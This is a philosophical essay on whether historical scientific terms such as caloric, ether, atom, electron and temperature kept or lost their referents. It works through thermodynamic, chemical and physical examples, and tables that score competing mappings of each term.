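The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, comparing an engine to a water mill. In his theory, caloric drives the engine as it falls from a hot body to a cold one, just as water drives a wheel, and the same amount reaches the cold body as left the hot one. Mendoza's *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics* describes the standard account, which is that Carnot drew many valid conclusions from this theory long before James Joule accurately measured how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat.

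Suppose an engine works between a body at 400 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and one at 300 kelvins. The engine is reversible, meaning it could run backwards and put everything back as it was. It takes 1,200 joules of heat from the hot body, does 300 joules of work and gives 900 joules of heat to the cold body. The entropy transferred with the heat is the heat divided by the temperature. The second column of figures shows what happens if the hot body touches the cold one, with no engine, and gives it the same 1,200 joules. Both bodies are large enough for their temperatures to stay almost constant.

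| | Reversible engine | Direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| Heat that leaves the hot body | 1,200 J | 1,200 J |
| Heat that reaches the cold body | 900 J | 1,200 J |
| Entropy that leaves the hot body | 1,200 / 400 = 3 J/K | 1,200 / 400 = 3 J/K |
| Entropy that reaches the cold body | 900 / 300 = 3 J/K | 1,200 / 300 = 4 J/K |

In the engine, 300 joules of heat become work, but all the entropy reaches the colder body. So if "caloric" means entropy, Carnot was right that none of it is lost. When the bodies touch, all the heat reaches the colder body, but the entropy increases from 3 to 4 joules per kelvin. Calorimetry, the measurement of heat, deals with cases like this, in which no work is done. There, "caloric" has to mean heat for the old law that caloric is conserved to be true.

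Counting exceptions does not break the tie. The following statements are a fair sample of what caloric theorists accepted.

| Old statement | Heat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of caloric stays the same when a hot body warms a cold one | True | False |
| A calorimeter measures how much caloric a body gives off | True | False |
| The amount of caloric stays the same in a reversible engine | False | True |
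| A gas that returns to its original state contains as much caloric as before | False | True |
| Melting ice takes up caloric without getting warmer | True | True |
| Caloric is a fluid whose particles repel each other | False | False |

The heat and entropy mappings each have one rule and three exceptions, so they tie however heavily the historian penalizes exceptions. If a rule counts for 10 units and an exception for 5, each totals 25. A third mapping, which uses heat for calorimetry and entropy for engines, has two rules and one exception, so it also totals 25. If exceptions count for more than 5 units, with a rule still at 10, the third mapping is the simplest, though counting the words needed to say which rule applies where could change that. A different list of statements could favour either heat or entropy.

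Carnot's own words suggest that his term "caloric" referred to heat rather than entropy. In a footnote to his book he wrote that he used "quantity of caloric" and "quantity of heat" interchangeably, and that the calorimeter measures this quantity. In notes he left unpublished, he came to think that heat is a form of motion, and he estimated how much of it an engine destroys to produce a given amount of work. He did not say that caloric survives in the engine and that he had been wrong about how to measure it. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, who founded thermodynamics around 1850, also went on talking about heat but gave up the belief that engines conserve it. Clausius later coined "entropy" for a quantity he regarded as new.

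Physicists disagreed about which belief about mass to keep, but almost all their corrections to the theory of heat went the same way, so there is better evidence that "quantity of caloric" referred to heat than that "mass" referred to proper mass. Translating "quantity of caloric" as "entropy" makes Carnot's reasoning come out true, which is a good reason to admire the reasoning but not to think that he was talking about entropy.

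Norton claims that "caloric" referred to heat wherever heat and work are not exchanged. These are the cases where caloric theorists were right that heat is conserved. But Carnot did not start talking about a different quantity when he turned from calorimeters to engines, so it would be simpler to say that the word referred to heat in both cases and that he was wrong to think heat was conserved in engines.

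This applies only when people were talking about amounts. When Lavoisier or Laplace described caloric as a fluid that pushes the particles of bodies apart, the word referred to nothing, because there is no such fluid. This conclusion would change if we found a text in which a caloric theorist, having learned that engines use up heat, insisted that caloric was something else that engines do not use up. If several theorists had said so, mapping caloric to entropy would be worth reconsidering.

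### What physicists meant by "ether"

A similar comparison favours giving "ether" a referent. Five common beliefs about the ether were that it carries light waves, holds their energy on the way, fills the space between the stars, is a material or mechanical substance, and is something the earth moves through at a definite speed. If "ether" named the electromagnetic field, the first three are true and the last two false, so the total is 10 units for the mapping plus 5 for each exception, or 20. If it named nothing, all five are false and the total is 25. The field mapping is simpler as long as an exception counts for more than about 3.3 units.

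James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe the field, would have rejected this mapping. Stanford quotes the end of Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), where he insists that energy that has left one body but not yet reached another must be somewhere, and that only a material substance can hold it. So Psillos's core description leaves out the property that Maxwell gave as his reason for believing in the ether.

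The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz removed most of the ether's mechanical properties. His ether stayed at rest everywhere, and matter passed through it without pushing it. But in *The Theory of Electrons* (1909), he still credited it with a certain degree of substantiality and described it as the seat of the electromagnetic field. This distinguishes the ether from the field, but translating his "ether" as "electromagnetic field" gives both terms the same referent.

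Albert Einstein called the ether superfluous in 1905, but in a 1920 lecture at Leiden he said that in a sense it exists. General relativity gives space physical properties of its own, and he was willing to call space with these properties an ether. He added that this ether does not consist of parts that can be followed through time, and that the idea of motion does not apply to it. Although he was the readiest of the three to redefine the word, he did not use it for the electromagnetic field, which he distinguished from this gravitational ether.

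Experiments support the same conclusion. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect on light of the earth's motion through the ether, and found nothing like the effect they expected. They were looking for something the earth could move through at a measurable speed, and according to relativity the electromagnetic field is not like that.

It therefore seems best to say that "ether" in Maxwell's and Lorentz's work did not refer to anything, even though this is not the simplest mapping. Rivat reaches the same conclusion by asking what physicists had evidence for at the time. Diffraction and interference gave them good evidence that light behaves like a wave at fairly large distances, but they had no good evidence about the fine structure of an underlying medium. On this view, Fresnel could refer to light and describe its waves correctly even though his word for the medium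 had no referent. The bright spot follows from the path lengths, which are the same whatever the waves are made of.

Physicists might easily have kept the words "caloric" and "ether". Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what we would say now if they had. He thinks that accidents of language have misled philosophers, since physicists can keep a word through a radical change of theory or drop it while keeping the theory. If everyone had followed Einstein's suggestion to keep "ether", textbooks today would say that the ether exists, but that would not show that Maxwell had been talking about Einstein's ether.

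Better evidence would come from physicists who were working when the theory changed. Suppose letters from around 1910 showed that many of them, once convinced that the field needs no medium, told colleagues they had discovered what the ether really was, and that the colleagues took this as a correction rather than a new use of the word. Translating "ether" as "field" would then fit how physicists used the word as well as fitting the equations. If they mostly wrote that the field had turned out to need no ether, then "ether" had been their word for the medium, and there was no medium for it to refer to.

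## Whether atom and electron outlived their own definitions

Physicists dropped the word "ether" after deciding that light needs no medium. But they kept "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after learning that atoms have parts. They also kept "electron", which first named an amount of charge and is now used in a theory where electrons have no definite position. A name can evidently keep its referent after its users give up a belief they had treated as part of its definition. It is harder to say which beliefs they could not have given up without changing the referent.

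### Dalton's simple and compound atoms

The English chemist John Dalton published his atomic theory in 1808. He supposed that the atoms of an element all have the same weight, that different elements have different atoms, and that elements combine by joining whole atoms. This explained why a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions. It also explained the amounts that combine when two elements form more than one compound. For example, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make carbon monoxide and with 32 grams to make carbon dioxide. The second amount of oxygen is twice the first because each carbon atom takes one oxygen atom in the first gas and two in the second.

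Dalton had to guess how many atoms of each element joined to form a compound. If chemists knew only one compound of two elements, he assumed one atom of each. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, so by this rule an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. (Dalton's own measurements gave 7.) Later chemists found that water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, which makes the ratio 16. They concluded that he had been wrong about the weight of oxygen atoms, not that he had been talking about something else.

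His belief that atoms are indivisible seems more central. In lecture notes from about 1810, Dalton explained that he preferred "atom" to "particle" or "molecule" because it conveys indivisibility. But in the same passage he defended the phrase "compound atom" for the smallest portion of carbonic acid, now called carbon dioxide. Such an atom can be divided, he said, but it then stops being carbonic acid and becomes charcoal and oxygen. So Dalton used "atom" for a portion of a substance that nobody could divide without destroying the substance. By that standard, an oxygen atom would still be an atom even if someone could break it into parts that were not oxygen.

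After a congress at Karlsruhe in 1860, chemists increasingly used "molecule" for what Dalton had called compound atoms and kept "atom" for the elements. A historian therefore needs two rules to translate Dalton's "atom", one for compound atoms and one for simple ones, but Dalton usually made clear which he meant.

### Chemical and physical atoms

Arabatzis notes in *Hidden entities and experimental practice* that scientists used atoms to explain the laws of combining proportions, though many considered atoms dispensable fictions. Some chemists avoided the dispute by distinguishing two meanings of the word. Chemical atoms were the units that combine in reactions, whatever they consist of. Physical atoms were the ultimate, indivisible pieces of matter.

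The German chemist August Kekulé stated this position in 1867. As a chemist, he thought that atoms exist if the word means particles that chemical changes do not divide further, though he did not believe in atoms in the literal sense of indivisible particles. He said that atoms in the chemical sense would still be the units of chemistry even if someone later discovered what they consist of.

Physicists tended to define the atom more strictly. Maxwell began a lecture in 1873 by defining an atom as a body that cannot be cut in two. According to Pollock's *The Discovery of the Electron*, most physicists at the end of the nineteenth century believed atoms were indivisible. An editor's note in *Elements and Atoms* adds that some scientists, including J. J. Thomson, already thought atoms had a structure.

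Each meaning gives a different mapping into current physics. The first uses the definition and maps "atom" to whatever is indivisible, which, as far as anyone knows, means electrons, quarks (the constituents of protons and neutrons) and a few other particles. The second uses the chemical role and maps "atom" to the unit that combines in fixed proportions. The table compares the two mappings on six statements that many chemists accepted by 1890.

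| Old statement | Whatever is indivisible | The unit that combines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can divide an atom | True | False |
| Chemical reactions neither create nor destroy atoms | True | True |
| Each element has its own kind of atom | False | True |
| An oxygen atom weighs about 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom | False | True |
| The smallest portion of water contains three atoms | False | True |
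| All atoms of an element weigh the same | False | False |

If each rule counts for 10 units and each exception for 5, the first mapping totals 30 and the second 20. The second is simpler as long as exceptions carry any penalty above zero. It also agrees with what Kekulé said he meant. McLeish doubted that there is always a fact about what a speaker would have said on learning the truth. That doubt doesn't apply to Kekulé, because he answered the question thirty years before it arose.

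The first mapping would be more faithful for a physicist who really meant Maxwell's definition. After the electron was discovered, such a physicist should have said that oxygen does not consist of atoms after all. Thomson could have said this in 1897, when, as Nola (2008) reports in *The Optimistic Meta-Induction and Ontological Continuity*, he called the tiny particles he had found "primordial atoms". But he renamed them "corpuscles" for brevity and continued to speak of atoms of hydrogen and oxygen. In his 1906 Nobel lecture, he said that the atom is not the ultimate limit to the subdivision of matter. That would have been a contradiction if "atom" had meant "whatever is indivisible", but nobody in his audience seems to have taken it for one.

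The Irish physicist George FitzGerald worried about a different consequence of Thomson's results. If losing a corpuscle broke up an atom, physicists might be "on the track of the alchemists", who had hoped to turn one substance into another. He suggested that such particles can pass from atom to atom without noticeably changing the atoms' characteristic properties. For FitzGerald, as for Dalton, an atom had to remain the smallest portion of a particular element, and it could do so even after losing a small piece.

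### Isotopes and the choice between weight and charge

The last statement in the table is false on both mappings because atoms of one element can differ in weight. Chemists studying radioactivity had found many supposed new elements that decayed at different rates, but no chemical method could separate some of them once they were mixed. In 1913 the British chemist Frederick Soddy named such substances isotopes, from the Greek for "same place", because they share a place in the periodic table. The following year Theodore Richards, an American chemist, reported atomic weights between about 206.4 and 206.9 for lead from radioactive ores, compared with about 207.2 for ordinary lead.

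Until then, atomic weight and chemical behaviour had nearly always agreed in sorting the elements. Tellurium was an exception, because it weighs more than iodine but behaves chemically like an element that belongs before it in the periodic table. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev put it there and supposed that its measured weight was wrong. He trusted behaviour more than weight in this case, but he still expected the two to agree.

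Henry Moseley, an English physicist, found a better guide in the X-rays that elements give off. For the strongest line in an element's X-ray spectrum, the frequency f follows approximately the rule

√f ∝ Z − 1,

where Z is the number of positive charges in the nucleus. Cobalt has a Z of 27 and nickel a Z of 28, so the square roots of their frequencies should be as 26 to 27. Moseley's measurements agreed. They placed cobalt before nickel, as its chemistry did, although cobalt is slightly heavier.

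Chemists now had to choose whether atomic weight or nuclear charge defines an element. Defining elements by weight would make ordinary lead a mixture of four elements. Worse, it would group the most common atoms of argon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, with the most common atoms of calcium, a metal that reacts with water, since both weigh about 40 times as much as a hydrogen atom. Nuclear charge makes lead one element and keeps argon and calcium separate. Kasimir Fajans, another chemist who worked on radioactivity, preferred to count isotopes as different elements. Friedrich Paneth and George de Hevesy answered him with experiments in which replacing one isotope of lead with another in an electric cell did not change the voltage. In 1923 an international committee on the elements adopted nuclear charge as the definition.

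The mapping by charge is also far simpler. Mapping "lead" to atoms with 82 nuclear charges takes one rule and makes one old belief false, that all lead atoms weigh the same, for a total of 15 units. Mapping it to four elements of different weights takes four rules and makes it false that lead is an element, for a total of 45.

For most elements, the committee's choice confirmed what chemists had already been talking about. Every ordinary bottle of chlorine contains roughly three atoms of weight 35 for each atom of weight 37, so chemists' samples never tied the word "chlorine" to either weight. The nuclear charge also determines how many electrons a neutral atom has, which explains nearly everything a chemist can observe about it. On the causal theory, then, "chlorine" named atoms with a nuclear charge of 17 before anyone had heard of nuclei, and Dalton was wrong about their weights.

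Hydrogen is a less clear case. In 1931 the American chemist Harold Urey and his colleagues found deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms weigh twice as much as ordinary hydrogen atoms. Water containing deuterium freezes at 3.8 degrees Celsius and is about 11 per cent denser than ordinary water. Soddy refused to call deuterium an isotope of hydrogen, because he had defined isotopes as chemically inseparable and chemists could separate these two. His colleagues overruled him, but he was not obviously misusing his own word. Nola cites the names of the elements as good evidence that most scientific terms keep their referents. This is fair for lead and chlorine, but for hydrogen it depends partly on the choice to count deuterium as hydrogen, which earlier usage had not settled.

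### Stoney's unit of charge and Larmor's twist in the ether

The Irish physicist George Stoney introduced "electron" for a quantity, not a particle. When an electric current passes through a solution and breaks up a compound, the amount of each element it releases is proportional to the charge that has passed. Releasing one gram of hydrogen, for instance, takes about 96,000 coulombs. In modern figures this is about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so each atom accounts for

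96,000 / (6 × 10²³) = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

Stoney made the same division with a poor estimate of the number of atoms, and his answer was about a sixteenth of the modern value. In 1891 he named this smallest quantity of electricity the electron. He believed that electrons stay permanently attached to atoms and their oscillations disturb the ether.

Other physicists wanted a theory of what carries charge. According to HuffPost, Lorentz began writing equations in 1892 for tiny bodies with definite masses and charges, and used the equations to explain how materials conduct electricity and reflect light. He first called these bodies ions, then adopted "electrons" around 1899.

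In 1894, at FitzGerald's suggestion, Joseph Larmor borrowed the word "electron" for a structure in the ether with an empty core and a twist in the surrounding medium. He supposed that all matter consisted of such structures. Nola concludes that Larmor's "electron" named nothing, because nothing fits this description, whereas Stoney's named a unit of charge.

A historian might still prefer a single rule that maps every early use of "electron" to the modern particle. Four old statements would then be false:

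- An electron is a quantity of electricity (Stoney).
- The charge on a hydrogen ion is one electron (Stoney).
- Electrons are permanently attached to atoms (Stoney).
- Electrons are twists in the ether (Larmor).

The total is 10 + 20 = 30 units. A second mapping has a separate rule that maps Stoney's uses to the unit of charge. This makes the first two statements true, but the extra rule adds 10 units, so the total is again 30.

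The hydrogen ion breaks the tie because it has no electrons in the modern sense, having lost the atom's only one, yet it carries exactly one of Stoney's units, with a positive sign. The charges that Stoney calculated from electrolysis therefore include cases where the modern particle is missing, so his word cannot have named that particle.

Nola's verdict on Larmor depends on counting the whole description, including the twist. Someone who treated the twist as a theory about electrons, and identified electrons as the carriers of the unit charge, could have used the word "electron" to refer to the modern particle. FitzGerald seems to have done this in 1897, when he suggested that cathode rays are free electrons and did not mention the ether. If Larmor's later papers apply the word to particles in experiments and treat their structure as an open question, Kitcher's approach of treating each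 token of a word separately would suit him better than Nola's single verdict.

### Thomson's corpuscles

Physicists had been experimenting on the particles for forty years before Thomson measured them. In 1857 Julius Plücker sent electricity through a glass tube containing very little gas and saw a green glow on the glass. He could move the glow with a magnet. Johann Hittorf showed that an object inside the tube casts a shadow in the glow, so something must travel in straight lines from the negative electrode, the cathode. He called it glow rays, but Eugen Goldstein's name, "cathode rays", lasted.

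Scientists disagreed about what cathode rays were. Goldstein thought they were waves in the ether, and William Crookes thought they were charged gas molecules. Nola argues that both men were talking about the same thing, because they identified it by its effects in the tube and offered their theories as explanations of those effects. On his account, the description that fixes the reference includes only what experimenters could observe or measure. Plücker also believed that material from the cathode caused the glow, and if the description had included that belief, "cathode rays" would have referred to nothing.

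Thomson's measurements gave physicists a way to recognize the particles outside the tube. His method, as he explained it in the Nobel lecture reprinted in *Elements and Atoms*, has two steps. He first set an electric field X against a magnetic field H so that their forces on the rays cancelled. If e is a particle's charge and v its speed, then

Hev = Xe, so v = X/H.

Next he switched off the magnet and measured the distance d by which the electric field alone deflected the rays over a length l. A particle of mass m takes a time l/v to cross that length and accelerates sideways at Xe/m, so

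d = ½(Xe/m)(l/v)², and therefore e/m = 2dv²/(Xl²).

| | Thomson, 1897 | Thomson, 1906 | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge divided by mass (electromagnetic units per gram) | 0.7 to 3.3 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.76 × 10⁷ |
| Charge (electromagnetic units) | not measured | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Mass (grams) | not measured | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |

By 1906 Thomson had the charge-to-mass ratio right to within about 4 per cent, although his charge and mass were both about a third too small. He needed only the ratio to recognize the particles, and it was the same for every gas and metal he tried. By contrast, Goldstein's canal rays, which travel the other way through holes in the cathode, consist of ions of many kinds, so a magnet bends them by different amounts depending on the gas. The constant ratio for cathode rays was good evidence that they consisted of one kind of particle.

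Physicists who agreed on the ratio still disagreed about what cathode rays were. According to Arabatzis, Walter Kaufmann in Germany thought they were waves in the ether and Paul Villard in France thought they were charged particles of hydrogen, but both accepted Thomson's value. By 1901 Kaufmann had given a public lecture on the development of the concept of electrons, which Skulls in the Stars' *The story of the electron (1901)* (2023) introduces in translation. Since he kept investigating the same rays, it is natural to say that he had changed his mind about their nature.

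In 1897 Thomson believed that all matter consists entirely of corpuscles, and he speculated about how they form atoms. Nola therefore finds "corpuscle" ambiguous. If the experiments fixed its reference, it named electrons, but if Thomson's whole theory did, it named nothing. Thomson's later behaviour supports the first reading. In 1906 he concluded that the number of corpuscles in an atom roughly equals its atomic weight. That gives hydrogen about one corpuscle, while a hydrogen atom made only of corpuscles would need about 1,700. He gave up the belief that corpuscles make up all matter but kept using the word. He avoided "electron" until about 1915, so the particle had two names for years.

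### What persisted through quantum theory

In 1913 Bohr described the electron in a hydrogen atom as circling the nucleus only in certain orbits. In 1925 Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck proposed that electrons also have spin, a fixed amount of angular momentum that does not depend on their movement through space. Spin added to what physicists believed about the electron, but they were about to give up the orbits as they adopted quantum mechanics.

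According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In Bohr's smallest orbit, the radius multiplied by the electron's momentum equals ħ. So if the electron's position is uncertain by the length of the radius, its momentum is uncertain by at least half its value, and it can't follow a definite orbit. But Thomson could safely treat the corpuscles in his cathode rays as particles with definite paths. For a corpuscle moving at a tenth of the speed of light through a slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, the uncertainty in its sideways momentum can be as small as one fifty-millionth of its forward momentum.

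Quantum field theory, developed from the late 1920s, departs further from Thomson's picture. It describes electrons as quanta of a field that fills space, roughly the smallest steps by which the field can gain energy. Hao points out that such electrons cannot be strictly localized or counted. Physicists can count the electrons that enter and leave a collision. During the collision, the total charge is definite but the number of electrons generally is not, because electrons can appear together with positrons, their positively charged counterparts.

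Arabatzis, in *Representing Electrons*, argues that such large differences between descriptions of the electron do not undermine its stable identity. He calls his method biographical and follows the changing representations from 1891 to 1925 without assuming that they represent something real. Bain's review of *Representing Electrons* explains that Arabatzis treats a discovery as the formation of a consensus, and dates the consensus about electrons to well after 1897. It formed partly because experiments on cathode rays, radioactive substances, hot metals and spectra gave roughly the same ratio of charge to mass. For spectra, the evidence is the splitting of spectral lines in a magnetic field, which Pieter Zeeman observed in 1896. In the simplest case, a field of strength B shifts a line's frequency by

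(e/m)B/4π.

In a field of one tesla, the spectral line shifts by about 14 billion cycles per second, or one part in 36,000 for yellow sodium light. A physicist could therefore measure the charge-to-mass ratio inside an atom and compare it with the ratio in a cathode-ray tube.

Jonathan Bain and John Norton, who also wrote about dense and sparse meanings, make a stronger claim. As Nola reports their 2001 paper, they argue that each new theory of the electron kept a growing core of properties from its predecessors, including the charge, the ratio of charge to mass and, later, spin. They also find continuity in structure, by which they mean the smallest part of the latest theory that explains why earlier theories succeeded. For the electron, this is the Hamiltonian, a formula for its energy. In classical physics it is

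H = (p − eA)²/2m + eφ,

where p is momentum and A and φ describe the electromagnetic field. Relativity replaces it with

H = √[(p − eA)²c² + m²c⁴] + eφ.

With no field, the two formulas nearly agree at low speeds, apart from the constant mc² that relativity adds. For the fastest rays Thomson reported, at about a third of the speed of light, the classical energy of motion is only about 3 per cent too high. Nola concludes that electrons satisfy neither formula perfectly, but that they satisfy the second better, and the versions that include spin and the quantum field better still. He uses Lewis's idea of a near-realization to argue that all these formulas pick out the same particle.

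The formula applies to any charged particle, so it can't single out the electron without the numbers. The charge isn't enough either, because a muon, an unstable particle found in cosmic rays, has the same charge and spin as an electron but about 207 times the mass. The ratio of charge to mass does distinguish the two, so it is the most useful item in Bain and Norton's core.

Even the charge-to-mass ratio identifies electrons only under certain conditions. Kaufmann found that it appears to fall for very fast electrons from radioactive substances. For an electron moving at 0.9 of the speed of light, a physicist who uses relativistic mass gets less than half the usual ratio. In the semiconductor gallium arsenide, electrons respond to an electric field as if their mass were about a fifteenth of its normal value. In quantum field theory, the effective charge increases by a few per cent in very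 energetic collisions. Physicists still call all of these electrons because they can explain why the numbers change. Hao's proposal to include the experimental conditions in the description fits this practice well.

So measured constants can preserve the reference of "electron" from Thomson to a field theorist, if they include the ratio and the conditions of measurement. They can't extend it back to Stoney, who had only the charge. Bain's review also objects that a stable core is not by itself a good reason to believe that the core describes something real. Arabatzis accepts this and leaves it to the realist to supply a reason. This is a serious gap in an argument for realism, but a historian who already accepts modern physics can use the core to decide which modern particle Thomson meant.

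A field theorist could also ask whether Thomson named the quanta or the field. Rivat calls the general problem referential tracking: when several things at different scales lie behind the same observations, a theory of reference must determine which of them the word names. Thomson seems clearly to have named the quanta, because he counted his corpuscles, weighed them and asked how many an atom contains, and none of this makes sense for a single field that fills all of space. His mistaken belief that their number is always definite was still a belief about the quanta.

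### Evidence that would settle the question

In 1927 Thomson's son George passed electrons through thin films and obtained the rings that waves produce. The wavelength was about what the French physicist Louis de Broglie had predicted. The next year the elder Thomson lectured on the waves that accompany an electron, and he treated his son's result as a discovery about the particles he himself had measured in 1897. This is the best evidence that he and the quantum theorists were talking about the same thing.

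To tell whether "atom" kept its referent, it would help to know how chemists before 1897 responded to William Prout's proposal that all elements are compounds of hydrogen. If most chemists who took the proposal seriously said that oxygen atoms might have parts, Kekulé's usage was common, and "atom" kept its referent. If they said that oxygen might have no atoms of its own, "atom" applied only to what fit its definition, and physicists later changed what it names.

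Stoney lived until 1911, and by then most physicists used "electron" for Thomson's particle. The case for giving his word a separate referent would be weaker if a letter showed that he welcomed the particle as the discovery of what he had named, and stronger if it showed him complaining that physicists had taken his name for a unit of charge and applied it to a thing that carries one.

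## What temperature means beyond the range of its first tests

People first measured temperature with liquids in glass tubes. Mercury, the best of these liquids, freezes in a Siberian winter and boils well below the melting point of iron, but people still talked about the temperature of Siberian air and molten iron. If "temperature" already referred to something in those conditions, later instruments could show that the early figures were wrong. Otherwise, whoever built the next thermometer was partly deciding what the word would mean.

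### Why thermometers disagreed

The maker of an early thermometer marked the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the tube between the marks into equal parts. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of that name, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

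Equal divisions on a thermometer are accurate only if the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree. The three liquids expand in different patterns (water even shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees), so at most one of them can be accurate. To find out which, someone would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which nobody could know without an accurate thermometer.

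In 1772 the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, for example, should give a mixture at 50. In a mixture he calculated to be at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury as the closest. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. Dalton denied this and thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy thought they were colder.

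In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided such assumptions by asking only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. When his air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out, this showed that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from it by almost 3 degrees at about 320.

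Regnault's test relies on the principle that a physical property has only one value in a given situation. This principle counts against the shortest translation of old temperature records, which replaces "temperature" with "the reading of a mercury thermometer". That translation makes every careful reading true, but it also gives an oven two temperatures at once if mercury thermometers made of different glass disagree inside it. It also implies that the air in Siberia was at −120 degrees Fahrenheit when Johann Gmelin's thermometer showed that value on an expedition in the 1730s. His mercury had frozen, which happens at about −40. Later investigators treated −120 as a false reading, so they were not using "temperature" to mean whatever the mercury showed.

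### Wedgwood's figure for melting iron

At the other end of the scale, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. To connect his clay degrees with Fahrenheit's, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could measure both at temperatures where mercury still worked and at temperatures where clay had begun to shrink. He concluded that his zero was 1,077°F and that each of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's. NYU's notes report that cast iron melted at 130 of his degrees, so its melting point was

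1,077 + 130 × 130 = 17,977°F.

The modern figure for the melting point of cast iron is between 2,100 and 2,190°F. A revised conversion brought Wedgwood's figure down to 8,696°F, still about four times too high. His critics used the melting of ice, the expansion of platinum and other methods, and got results between 1,601 and 3,479°F. Chang argues that none of these methods was better established than Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other much better than with his.

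In 1927 the American physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it, so a new procedure strictly needs a new name. On this view Wedgwood was not wrong about the temperature of molten iron, because shrinking clay and expanding mercury measure different things. But Wedgwood wrote of his clay scale that he still had to find out "what the heats meant by its degrees really are", and he built the silver link to do so. He meant his figure to describe the same quantity that Fahrenheit's scale measured, so it could be wrong.

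According to Chang, people applied the word "temperature" to furnaces before they could measure how hot furnaces were because they already had simple causal beliefs about temperature. He proposes two tests for extending a measurement. The new method should agree with whatever the word already means in the new range, and it should agree with the old method where both work. Wedgwood's method failed the second test badly once people could check it. Independent methods later agreed with each other, which is good evidence that "temperature" already referred to something in a furnace.

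### Thomson's scale and the kelvin

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, granted in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) that thermometry had "as complete a practical solution of the problem as can be desired". He was dissatisfied with the theory because even the air thermometer defined temperature by the behaviour of one substance. He therefore defined a degree so that a unit of heat falling by one degree in a perfect engine would yield the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

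In 1854 he and Joule replaced this with a definition in three parts:

1. Two bodies have the same temperature if neither gives heat to the other when they touch.
2. If one gives heat to the other, its temperature is higher.
3. The ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that a reversible engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other.

A perfectly reversible engine that takes in 1,200 joules from a hot body and gives 900 to a cold one fixes the ratio of their temperatures at 4 to 3, whatever substance is inside the engine. Nobody can build such an engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same ratios. He also argued that experimenters could estimate how far real gases depart from the ideal by measuring how the gases change temperature when forced through a porous plug. That measurement requires a thermometer, so physicists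 had to start with an imperfect one and correct it.

The present definition of the kelvin does not mention any substance either. Until 2019 the kelvin was 1/273.16 of the temperature at which ice, water and steam can exist together. According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures' official guide, *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), it is now the change in temperature T that changes the thermal energy kT by 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, now exact by definition. The guide allows any method that can connect a temperature to the fixed constants.

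For everyday calibration, laboratories use agreed scales that assign fixed numbers to events such as the freezing of a pure metal. BIPM distinguishes these numbers from true thermodynamic temperature and keeps them unchanged while a scale is in force, even if research shows that they are slightly wrong. If BIPM took temperature to be whatever its official procedure produced, it could not say that the procedure was wrong. The official usage agrees with Wedgwood's on this point.

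### Negative temperature in ten spins

The 2019 definition fixes the size of the unit, but it does not settle what temperature is in every system. For that, physicists use the equation

1/T = dS/dE,

where E is energy and S is entropy. The entropy is k multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements open to the system. But there are two ways to count the arrangements.

In a system of ten spins, each spin is a tiny magnet that can be in a low state with no energy or an excited state with energy ε. The number of possible arrangements rises from 120 with three spins excited to 210 with four, but falls from 120 with seven to 45 with eight. This count, which includes only the arrangements at a given energy, is named after Ludwig Boltzmann. Josiah Willard Gibbs considered a count that includes every arrangement up to that energy.

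| Excited spins | Arrangements at that energy | Temperature | Arrangements up to that energy | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 4 | 120 to 210 | 1.8 | 176 to 386 | 1.3 |
| From 7 to 8 | 120 to 45 | −1.0 | 968 to 1,013 | 22 |

The temperatures are in units of ε/k. The first, for example, is 1/ln(210/120). The Boltzmann temperature becomes negative once more than half the spins are excited, because Boltzmann's count then falls, while the Gibbs temperature stays positive because Gibbs's count can never fall.

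For large systems less than half excited, Boltzmann's and Gibbs's counts give almost the same temperature. With 1,000 spins, going from 300 excited to 301 gives a temperature of 1.185 on Boltzmann's count and 1.180 on Gibbs's, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the number of spins grows. But going from 700 to 701 gives −1.18 on Boltzmann's count and more than 10³⁷ on Gibbs's.

A system of spins at a negative temperature is hotter than any ordinary body. Most of its spins are excited, so losing energy increases the number of ways they can be arranged, and they give energy to any ordinary body they touch. As spins absorb energy, their temperature T rises from zero, reaching infinity when half of them are excited. It then jumps to minus infinity and rises towards zero, while 1/T falls throughout.

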